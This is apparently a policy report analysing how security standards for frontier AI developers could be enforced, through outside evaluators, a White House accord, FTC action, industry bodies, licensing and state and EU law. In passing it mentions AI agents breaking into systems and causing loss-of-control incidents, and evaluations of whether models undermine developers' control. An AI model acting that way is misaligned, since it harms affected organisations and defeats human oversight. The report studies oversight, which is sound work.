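|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
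| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | OpenAI chooses the staff it may interview and can withhold some information |
| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in the largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
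| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish findings |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of what the evaluators see. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the restrictions the article describes come largely from the announcements themselves. Mowshowitz is more generous in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to invite them voluntarily, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo won the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work,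 so readers can judge how much weight to give its findings.

None of the six assignments, as described, tests whether a thief could steal the weights. METR has a broad remit at Anthropic and may examine security practices there, but OpenAI's four evaluators mostly study how models behave.

Amodei cites as a precedent the bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. But those supervisors report to an authority that can order a bank to change, whereas METR can only publish what it finds. The developer also chooses its evaluators, and voluntary access can end quickly. In September, the month the White House asked developers to hold new models back from AISI, Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the British institute before release.

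### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it added no new regulatory requirements. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will:

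- run "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and prevent them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work and fixing any problems;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- appoint an independent committee of the board to oversee the work and receive the reports.

The first commitment directly addresses the agent break-ins of that summer. None of the four commitments covers protecting model weights from theft, which the 2023 commitments did. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single method of testing. PYMNTS, a business news site, adds that the accord carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish audit results. A company could therefore fail its audit and remain a signatory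 without telling anyone outside the company.

Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The accord suggests that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, but *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the accord does not support doing so immediately. The Cato Institute observes that the accord cannot bind a new developer that never signed it.

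The companies have since accepted deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that each would form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They would have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and would "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors could thus start up to a month before the minimum standards exist. The deadlines let outsiders check whether each company has hired an auditor, but they would need the audit reports to check whether the controls work.

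### Whether the FTC can punish a broken promise

Supporters of the accord argue that it is more enforceable than it looks, because a company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving its customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices. It has already used that power against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to protect consumers' data, as The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes.

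The argument works best when a developer's claim is specific. If a developer told customers that two people must approve every copy of its weights, and its records showed hundreds of copies with one approval, the FTC could easily show that the claim was false. It would still have to show that the claim mattered to customers, which is harder for stored weights than for customers' own data. A promise of "robust" controls would be much harder to disprove, because the company could say it considered its controls robust. The Cato Institute also asks whether a favourable audit would protect a company from legal action, which the accord does not specify.

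The penalty may also come too late. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It obtains an order against the company and can seek fines if the company later violates it. In the deterrence formula, the fine for a first offense is therefore close to zero, although the investigation, the bad publicity and the cost of complying with an order still harm the company.

Enforcing promises can also discourage companies from making them. A developer that promises a hardware limit of 1 gigabyte a day takes a legal risk that a rival with a vaguer promise avoids. And if a company openly withdraws a promise before breaking it, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge, the FTC can do little on the basis of that promise. The agency could instead argue that weak security is unfair to consumers whatever the company promised, but it would then need a standard for judging the security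 itself.

The FTC began investigating in the summer, before the accord, so its inquiry cannot have been a response to broken promises under it. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that on 14 October the agency sent the two companies subpoenas of more than 50 pages each for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and that a spokesperson confirmed them. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the inquiry also includes METR, which both companies had used to analyse incidents. By 4 November the FTC had announced no formal action against either company.

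The agency's independence is open to question. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the president's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy for an administration that favours self-policing. But he has said that companies should answer for the harm their chatbots cause.

California may test the argument first. The state already penalises large developers that violate their own published frameworks, and in November it sued OpenAI. It alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing models without necessary safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI will be able to contest these allegations in court.

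## An industry body that sets and enforces the standards

If Anthropic's pause pledge had been an industry body's rule, the company could have dropped it only by persuading its competitors to change the rule or by leaving the body. How much this would have restrained the company depends on how much membership was worth to it. A shop that loses its place in the payment card system, for example, can no longer take cards, and few shops can afford that.

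### How the card industry enforces its standard

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) protects card numbers and related data. American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded the council that maintains it. According to Mitch and colleagues, the standard has 12 requirements under six broad goals and arose from widespread fraud. One careless shop can expose cards from hundreds of banks, so every company in the system had a reason to want the others secure.

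The council writes the standard but does not enforce it. The card networks do that through a chain of contracts, without needing a regulator. A network such as Visa contracts with the banks that process card payments for merchants, and its rules make each bank responsible for its merchants' compliance. The bank puts the same duty into its contract with each merchant. If a merchant does not comply, the network charges the bank, which passes the charge on to the merchant. As a last resort, the bank can close the merchant's account.

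The checks depend on the merchant's size. A merchant with more than 6 million Visa or Mastercard transactions a year generally needs an annual assessment by a council-qualified assessor or its own trained staff. Most smaller merchants assess themselves with a questionnaire. Many also need a council-approved vendor to scan their internet-facing systems every three months. The merchant chooses and pays both the assessor and the scanning vendor.

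A dispute over a data breach at the US retailer Genesco shows what non-compliance can cost. Visa charged Genesco's two banks about $13.3 million, which the banks collected from the retailer. Only $10,000 of this was a fine for breaking the standard. The rest went towards fraud and other costs to the banks that had issued the affected cards. Liability for such losses might deter a company of Genesco's size, though the fine alone would hardly have done so. Genesco denied that it had broken the standard and sued Visa.

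Even the card networks find it hard to cut off a large company. Heartland Payment Systems, which processed payments for many merchants, had passed its security assessment before it disclosed in 2009 that intruders had stolen data on a vast number of cards. Visa removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies, but Heartland kept processing payments and returned to the list within months, after a new assessment. It later agreed to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued Visa cards.

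### Certificates for a shop with known flaws

Heartland's assessor may have been unlucky, since a company can become insecure after an honest assessment. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) tested the checks more directly in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*. They built an online shop, BuggyCart, with 35 security flaws they could switch on and off, so they knew what a good scan should find. They then had six of the industry's scanning services examine it.

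None of the six scanning services fully followed the council's scanning guidelines, and the shop obtained certificates while it still had major flaws. The researchers also wrote a simple scanner and ran it on 1,203 real shopping sites, 86 per cent of which had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. This result is weaker evidence against the scanning services, because a flawed site may never have passed a scan, or may have developed its flaws after passing one.

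The study doesn't show why the services missed so much, but they have little financial reason to be strict. A merchant wants a certificate quickly and can switch to another vendor if one keeps finding problems. An AI body that lets developers choose their auditors would give those auditors the same incentive to be lenient.

The body could use the researchers' method to check its auditors. It could build a small replica of a secure data centre with, say, 20 planted faults, such as a forgotten copy of the decoy weights or an account that can approve its own requests. An auditor that found only eight would lose its accreditation. This would cost far less than finding out which auditors were careless after a real theft.

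### What could replace the card networks

AI developers have no equivalent of the card networks. A developer that leaves an industry body can keep training and selling models unless someone it depends on refuses to deal with it.

| Who could apply pressure | What they could withhold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | The computers that train and run the model | Some developers own their data centres, and some providers compete with their customers or invest in them |
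| Chip suppliers | New chips | The developer keeps the chips it already has |
| Insurers | Cover, or a lower premium | A rich developer can do without insurance |
| Large customers | Contracts | They care most about their own data and may have no good substitute |

Cloud providers come closest to the role of the merchant's bank. They have contracts with developers, they could require a certificate as a condition of service, and losing access would hurt a developer immediately. But Google and Amazon would lose revenue by cutting off a developer, and both have invested in Anthropic, so cutting it off might also damage their investment. Google also builds frontier models itself, and is unlikely to cut off its own access to computing.

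Insurers would have to price the risk of stolen model weights before they could press developers to improve security, and there have been few thefts from which to estimate it. They could still require basic controls, as they might for any large company. But in the previous section's illustration, a stolen model did $100 billion of damage to outsiders. No developer would voluntarily buy that much cover, so the premium would reflect only a small part of the danger. Likewise, a hospital that buys a chatbot has good reason to ask how the developer protects patients' records, but much less reason to ask how many people can copy the model's weights.

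Developers can also bind each other by contract. Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement to stress-test each other's commercial models. Each would access the other's models through the kind of interface customers use, and neither would keep the other's data. Elon Musk proposed that rival labs test one another's models before release. Unlike an auditor who hopes to be hired again, a competitor has a strong motive to look for faults, but it also has a motive to exaggerate them. No developer will let a rival inspect the machines that hold its weights.

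How much leverage the body has limits how strict it can be. Let V be what a company would lose by leaving, and C the cost of complying with the standard over the same period. The company stays only if

V > C

Suppose that leaving the industry body would cost three developers $500 million, $300 million and $50 million a year. To keep all three, the body must set a standard that each can meet for less than it would lose by leaving, which means less than $50 million a year for the third. A standard that costs each developer $200 million a year would keep the first two but lose the third, which has the weakest commercial reason to be secure.

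The same limit applies to penalties. A member facing a fine larger than V will leave instead of paying, unless a contract obliges it to pay anyway. With V at $300 million and a 30 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty is at most $90 million, so a violation that saves more than that is still worthwhile. The body could raise this limit by requiring a deposit that members would forfeit for a serious violation. With a $1 billion deposit, the expected penalty would rise to 0.3 × $1.3 billion, or $390 million. The leading developers could probably afford this, but they would have to agree to it before any of them had a violation to hide.

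Payment card networks protect their own business when they punish a careless shop, because much of the cost of card theft falls on banks and merchants inside the system. If an AI model were stolen, much of the harm would fall on people outside the industry, and a rival developer might even gain customers from the victim's embarrassment.

### The chemical industry's programme without sanctions

Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme, is a useful test of what companies do when a standard mainly protects outsiders. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in the late 1980s, after a 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to commit to codes on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. In its early years, the programme required no independent certification and had no explicit sanctions for members that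 fell short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined whether joining made companies cleaner. They used 1987 to 1996 data from the federal Toxics Release Inventory, in which factories report their releases of listed chemicals. They weighted the releases by toxicity, because some chemicals are much more dangerous than others, and compared each factory's total with the amount expected for its size and industry. They then compared how fast members and non-members improved.

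Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The comparison with non-members was necessary because emissions were falling across the industry. A member could truthfully say that its factories were cleaner than before, even if they were improving more slowly than non-members' factories.

Companies chose whether to join, however, so the programme may not have caused the difference. Members might have owned plants that were harder to clean up. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to allow for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. This supports the earlier finding, although a statistical comparison cannot rule out every hidden difference between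 the groups.

The same researchers reached a much more favourable result on accidents, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that participation reduced the likelihood of an accident by about 69 per cent. The two results are compatible if companies used the programme mainly where it served their own interests. They would have had more reason to prevent explosions, which can destroy their plants and kill their staff, than pollution, which mostly harms the neighbours.

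Weight theft shares features of both cases. An industry body could probably help developers with measures they already want, such as finding forgotten servers and sharing news of attacks, but it would have a harder time getting them to adopt measures that mainly protect the public. In the investment example from the previous section, the best level of spending for society was $328 million above what the company would choose, and a body that can't impose sanctions gives the company little reason to spend the difference.

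A credible threat of expulsion may also affect who joins. Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection*, compared four trade association programmes. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, attracted the more polluting companies, but a forest products programme with explicit sanctions did not. With only four programmes, other differences between the industries could explain this. The finding still suggests asking whether any AI industry body has ever suspended a member. The chemical association later required outside certification, so the results for the 1990s do not describe its current programme.

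### RAND's model industry body

Mitch and colleagues have outlined a Frontier AI Security Standards Organization (FASSO) that would have some of the powers Responsible Care lacked. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to follow its rules. A range of interested parties would govern it by consensus, with separate committees for standards, compliance and disputes. The standards would probably be prescriptive, with some freedom over how to implement them.

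A developer would go through the following steps:

1. It registers its model and submits an assessment of its own security.
2. An outside auditor examines the developer.
3. A committee reviews the result and decides whether to certify.
4. The body adds the certificate to a public register.
5. The developer reports incidents and undergoes regular scans and further audits.

Suppose the standard allows 1 gigabyte of data a day to leave the machines that hold the weights. The developer states in its self-assessment that it complies, but the auditor sends out 100 gigabytes. The compliance committee could order a corrective plan with a deadline. If the developer still failed to install the limit, the body could suspend or withdraw the certificate and announce the reason. If the developer thought the auditor's test was unfair, it could take the matter to the disputes committee, so competitors on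 the compliance committee would not make the final decision.

The public register is a cheap and useful part of this design. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers could see that one had lost its certificate, without needing to understand the technical fault. The register would be more useful if it gave the date and scope of each audit. Otherwise, a customer could assume that a certificate for last year's model also covers this year's.

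The scans are less convincing because they would miss the undiscovered flaws that a foreign intelligence service may use. FASSO also has no equivalent of the attack tests in RAND's government-led model.

Companies would join mainly for fear of looking bad without a certificate, and Mitch and colleagues gave the approach medium-low ratings because this incentive is weak. They do think that companies may comply more sincerely with rules they helped to write, and that engineers who run these systems can spot a requirement that would not work. Both advantages matter in a young field, but when decisions require consensus, a company that dislikes a strict limit can keep objecting until the others settle for a weaker one.

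### From the Frontier Model Forum to SAFA

The leading developers already have a common organisation, the Frontier Model Forum. When Anthropic (2023) and its fellow founders announced it, they invited other frontier developers to join, and Amazon and Meta did so the following year. The Forum, which calls itself an industry-supported non-profit, identifies good practice, supports the development of standards, promotes research and helps organisations share information. It also helped to create a research fund of more than $10 million. None of this involves checking or punishing members, which may be why companies with very different views of regulation were willing to belong.

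The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would be more ambitious. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were discussing such an organisation before Dario Amodei publicly called for coordination on 12 September 2026. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. According to The Straits Times, it told reporters that the idea came from a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Hassabis had pointed to that proposal when he endorsed Amodei's essay, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

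Nearly everything else comes from unnamed sources. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on the Chinese business news site Wallstreetcn, gives a detailed account of that reporting, including a working group that was discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser.

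The reported names include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, were possible scientific advisers. ETV Bharat reported that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. 李 noted that some people on the list had heard nothing, so the list is weak evidence of who will run the body.

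SAFA is meant to support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and specify what the companies must do to honour their voluntary commitments. The last task could be valuable because the White House accord asks for "robust" controls, and SAFA could define requirements that an auditor can test, such as an alarm within ten minutes of an agent's first unauthorised connection.

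The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. CAISI already does some of this, but 李 reports that some in the group doubted it had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to add more. An in-house laboratory would give SAFA evidence that did not depend on an auditor the developer had chosen. But the companies that paid for the laboratory could cut its budget after an unwelcome result. The reported plans also deal much more with how models behave than with whether someone can steal their weights.

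The companies had originally wanted federal oversight. Stan reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李 adds that the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government did more. The accounts are compatible, since the two executives' objections may be why the order lacked support. If they are right, SAFA's independence from government was the companies' second choice. But both accounts rely on the same unnamed sources.

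| Point | Best available basis in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI is working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body | OpenAI's public statement |
| Hassabis supports an industry-wide body | His own public posts |
| The name, launch date, working group and candidates | Anonymous sources |
| No government oversight | Anonymous sources |
| Power to suspend or fine a member | Not announced |
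| Launch | No credible report by 4 December |

SAFA may also start work after its founders have begun setting standards elsewhere. People Matters reports that the signatories of the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The signatories include Meta and Nvidia as well as SAFA's three founders. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies promised to announce by 31 December how they would introduce their internal controls. If those controls differ from SAFA's eventual rules, an auditor will have to check the same developer against two standards. SAFA could avoid this by adopting the accord's minimum and adding requirements to it.

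### Who would be left out

Meta and many developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, were not expected to be in the first round of SAFA evaluations. According to 李, SAFA's standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough, as measured by benchmarks that SAFA would choose. Three companies would therefore help decide when their competitors needed testing.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs rules but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect. His company's later conduct supports his claim that he did not oppose standards in general. Cohere signed the Paris call for AI safety and security in November, as did Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international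 declaration on AI safety and security*. Signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards and to permit some independent testing. Google and Meta did not sign, and it remains unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

Costs that hardly matter to a large company can exclude a small one. A basic audit might cost $600,000, the top of Brundage and colleagues' estimated range. That is 6 per cent of revenue for a company earning $10 million a year and 0.006 per cent for one earning $10 billion. The cost of a secure building would widen the gap much further. The body could reduce the problem by charging fees in proportion to revenue and applying its expensive requirements only to the most capable models.

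If every certificate required a limit on how fast weights can leave a building, developers that publish their weights could never qualify, however carefully they protected their models before release or contained their agents. The industry body could solve this by issuing separate certificates for weight protection and agent containment. Customers would then need to understand that a company with only the containment certificate might still be well run.

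Leaving companies out also weakens protection. Thieves can target those companies instead, and the members' containment rules don't help a hospital attacked by a non-member's agents. The card industry avoids this problem because a merchant can lose its ability to take cards whether or not it agrees with the standard or belongs to the council. SAFA has no comparable power over Meta, whose chief executive has rejected industry-wide coordination, or over a developer in China. Its founders could make the standard a condition of doing business with them, but a rival that builds its own models has little need to deal with them.

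### Whether competitors may agree on this at all

US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver so that frontier labs could coordinate on safety standards. Fladgate reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, and warned that people could see this as "moat digging". He was concerned that coordination could entrench the few companies already at the frontier.

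A security standard may not need an antitrust waiver. Competitors in many industries write technical standards together, and courts usually weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. A rule requiring two people to approve every copy of a model's weights doesn't fix a price or stop anyone releasing a product. An agreement that all members will postpone their next model by six months is much riskier legally, because it reduces what customers can buy. Amodei has argued for both common standards and a slower pace of development, so it matters which of these a waiver would cover.

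How a body makes decisions also affects its legal risk. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after people connected with one manufacturer used their positions in the society to obtain a letter suggesting that a competitor's boiler safety device was unsafe. An AI body would run a similar legal risk if Google's engineers could declare a small rival's network insecure. Outside members on the committees and an independent appeal, as in RAND's model, would make such abuse harder.

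A 2004 law can limit the damages that standards organisations have to pay if they notify the government of their work. This protection doesn't extend to the companies taking part, and it applies only to organisations whose procedures are open and balance the interests involved. A body controlled by three developers would have difficulty qualifying.

The legal risk increases when the body uses suppliers to enforce its rules. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a maker of gas burners complained that an industry association had refused to approve its product after tests influenced by competitors, and that utilities would not supply gas for unapproved burners. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. An uncertified AI developer could make a similar complaint if several cloud providers agreed not to sell it computing power, especially if one of them sold a competing model. A provider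 that decided alone to require a certificate would face less legal risk, but the developer could move to another provider.

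## Government standards backed by law

A developer can leave an industry body or switch cloud providers, but it can avoid a law only by giving up the market that law covers. A legislature can also give inspectors the right to enter a data centre, read its logs and halt a training run. Whether a law makes models more secure depends on how much protection it requires and whether the agency enforcing it has staff who can check compliance.

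### RAND's statutory model

Mitch and colleagues have sketched such a law in some detail. Their hypothetical regime, SAFE-AI, would make CAISI a regulator within the Commerce Department. A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would make the major decisions, including where to draw the lines between three tiers of developer.

| Tier | Computing used in training | Main duties |
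|---|---|---|
| 1 (high risk) | More than 10^26 operations | A security plan to withstand foreign states, regular audits, attack tests by the government |
| 2 (medium risk) | 10^23 to 10^26 operations | A plan to meet basic prescriptive controls, yearly audits |
| 3 (low risk) | Less than 10^23 operations | Registration, basic controls, self-certification |

The amount of computing used to train a model is a crude measure of its danger, but a regulator can check it. A cluster of 50,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would cross the Tier 1 threshold in about 58 days. Developers would have to report their training runs and where the computing came from, and the regulator could check the reported total against the number of chips and the length of the run.

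The thresholds are illustrative, and the lower one looks too low. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, so a company that matched a six-year-old model would need a yearly audit.

The basic controls would roughly match RAND's SL3, and the results required of Tier 1 developers would roughly match SL3 and SL4. Even the strictest tier would therefore not reach SL5, the level meant to withstand a state's top-priority operations.

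A Tier 1 developer would look for weaknesses in its systems, buildings, staffing and suppliers, then write a plan for meeting each requirement. After the regulator had reviewed the plan, inspectors would visit the site and interview engineers and executives to check whether the company followed it. Teams from the National Security Agency (NSA) or the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, would try to break in. Both agencies already offer such tests to defence contractors free of charge.

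The developer would have to report any significant security incident within 72 hours of discovering it. It would also report quarterly on lesser incidents and how quickly it had detected them. Employees could report violations confidentially, which would help the regulator find unlogged copies of the weights.

If the developer failed an inspection, it would get a corrective plan, with perhaps 30 days to fix a critical failure and 90 days for a moderate one. The regulator would normally fine the developer only if it missed the deadline. For severe or repeated violations, the regulator could also halt training or deployment.

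### What the fines would deter

RAND's example fines start at $100,000 for faults such as late incident reports. For systemic security failures or wilful negligence, they start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day. In the earlier example, a developer saved $300 million by not building a secure site and had a 30 per cent chance of getting caught, so only a penalty above $1 billion would deter it. After d days, the fine in millions of dollars is

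F = 10 + 5d

The fine reaches $1 billion after 198 days, but RAND's suggested cap of 2 per cent of annual revenue would keep it below that for any company with revenue under $50 billion.

| Annual revenue | Largest total fine | Days to reach it | Largest saving it deters at 30% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $100 million | 18 | $30 million |
| $20 billion | $400 million | 78 | $120 million |
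| $50 billion | $1 billion | 198 | $300 million |
| $100 billion | $2 billion | 398 | $600 million |

Daily fines work better after the regulator has found the violation, because the developer can no longer hope to escape detection and compares the fine with the $300 million cost of the building. The fine passes that amount after 58 days. But the developer with $5 billion in revenue would still find it cheaper to pay its maximum fine of $100 million than to build.

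Nobody can construct a secure building in 30 days, so the regulator would have to extend the deadline or suspend the developer's operations. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would lose more than $1 billion in revenue if it could sell nothing for 19 days, so suspension is a much stronger threat than the fines. If hospitals and government departments relied on the current model, the regulator could leave it running and halt work on the developer's next one instead.

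### Conditions on federal contracts

The government could also impose security standards as a customer. In RAND's second model, SecureAI, the White House budget office would require agencies to buy only from authorised developers, and an extension of FedRAMP would run the programme. An accredited assessor would test each developer, which would have to renew its approval about every two years. A model that handled staff records would need protection equivalent to SL1 to SL3, while one used for law enforcement data would need SL4. The president could start the programme without a new law, but a later president could also end it without one.

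Government standards backed by law would close a gap. Federal agencies can already use several frontier models through government-approved cloud services, but Mitch and colleagues point out that developers don't have to apply the full set of government controls to the environments where they build the models. An agency could therefore use a well-protected copy of a model that someone tampered with during training.

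Purchasing conditions are a weak deterrent for a company that sells mainly to the public. If a developer had $300 million in federal contracts and a 30 per cent chance of getting caught, its expected loss from a violation would be $90 million, less than a third of the saving in the example. The programme would also cover only the models agencies use, so it would probably have missed the unreleased model behind OpenAI's July attack.

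### What European and state laws require

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must adequately protect it and its physical infrastructure. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with the European Commission's support, explains in more detail what counts as adequate. Developers that sign it must set a goal of protecting against insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any other attackers they expect. The Code suggests measures such as keeping a register of every device that stores the weights, but allows alternatives that achieve the same objective. Signatories must also report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days.

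Developers can refuse to sign, as Meta did, but must then show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines. It can also order a model off the European market.

California's law relies more heavily on the developer's own framework. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach, but it normally requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours rather than 15 days, and it creates an oversight office.

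| Law | Who writes the security standard | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The legislature sets a general duty, the Code adds detail, and the developer sets its security goal | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | The developer, in its published framework | No routine inspector; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
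| New York RAISE Act | The developer, in its published framework | An office in the Department of Financial Services receives filings; the attorney general can sue | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois's SB 315 is the same kind of measure as the two state laws. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the three as having common requirements, and Dario Amodei groups them as transparency legislation.

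None of these laws requires a fixed limit on outgoing data or a particular RAND level. A developer with weak protection can therefore comply if it describes that protection honestly, although in Europe the AI Office could decide that the protection was inadequate. If violations have a 30 per cent chance of being detected, a $1 million fine deters only those that save less than $300,000. The maximum European fine exceeds $1 billion for companies with revenue above about $33 billion, so it is a stronger deterrent for the largest developers.

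### The executive order and the bills in Congress

US federal policy still relies on voluntary cooperation. The executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The NSA director decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it sets no standard for protecting model weights.

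The order does not mention CAISI either. The Commerce Department has a consultative role through the director of NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. CAISI can test models that developers volunteer, but the order gives it no power to require developers to submit models.

Even this voluntary scheme met resistance. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump rejected a draft hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. BGR calls the final order a scaled-back version of the draft, but Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) describes the two as nearly identical.

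Several bills would go further, but none had become law by early December. Most of those in the following table appear in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

| Bill | Who would act | Main power or duty |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | Order a halt to development, release or internal use that poses an imminent catastrophic risk; the bill also requires audits and incident reports |
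| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | Require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and order a shutdown after certain incidents |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | NIST | Write standards for the secure use of AI agents |
| Senator Warner's SAFE AI Act (unrelated to RAND's model) | NIST | Lead a process for testing and verifying models |

The Kill Switch Act has the most impressive penalties. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that fines would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But they would punish a company for being unable or unwilling to shut down its systems, and would do little to prevent theft.

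The FRONTIER Act has the broadest support of the four, with 11 co-sponsors from both parties. As introduced, it covers developers training models with more than 10^26 operations and would prevent states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws survive. She may go ahead without her Republican co-author, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump could still veto the bill.

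### Whether the government should be able to block a model

Amodei supported transparency laws in 2025, when he thought the risks were still too unclear for detailed rules. In June 2026 he argued in *Policy on AI Exponential* that the risks had become clear enough for binding regulation. He compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are valuable but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He wants an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration.

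Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) outlines options for enforcement. An agency could seek fines or stop a developer from releasing more models if the developer had skipped a required evaluation, used an unqualified evaluator or denied the evaluator enough time or access. It could do the same if the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. To prevent abuse, the law could require the agency to go to court and forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. Anthropic accepts that legislators might start with a lighter regime.

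OpenAI also wants mandatory testing, but it would not let CAISI block a release. Under its blueprint, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend changes. The developer would publish its response and make the final decision. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI argues that CAISI first needs staff, money and technical credibility, and that several sources of expertise are better than a single gatekeeper.

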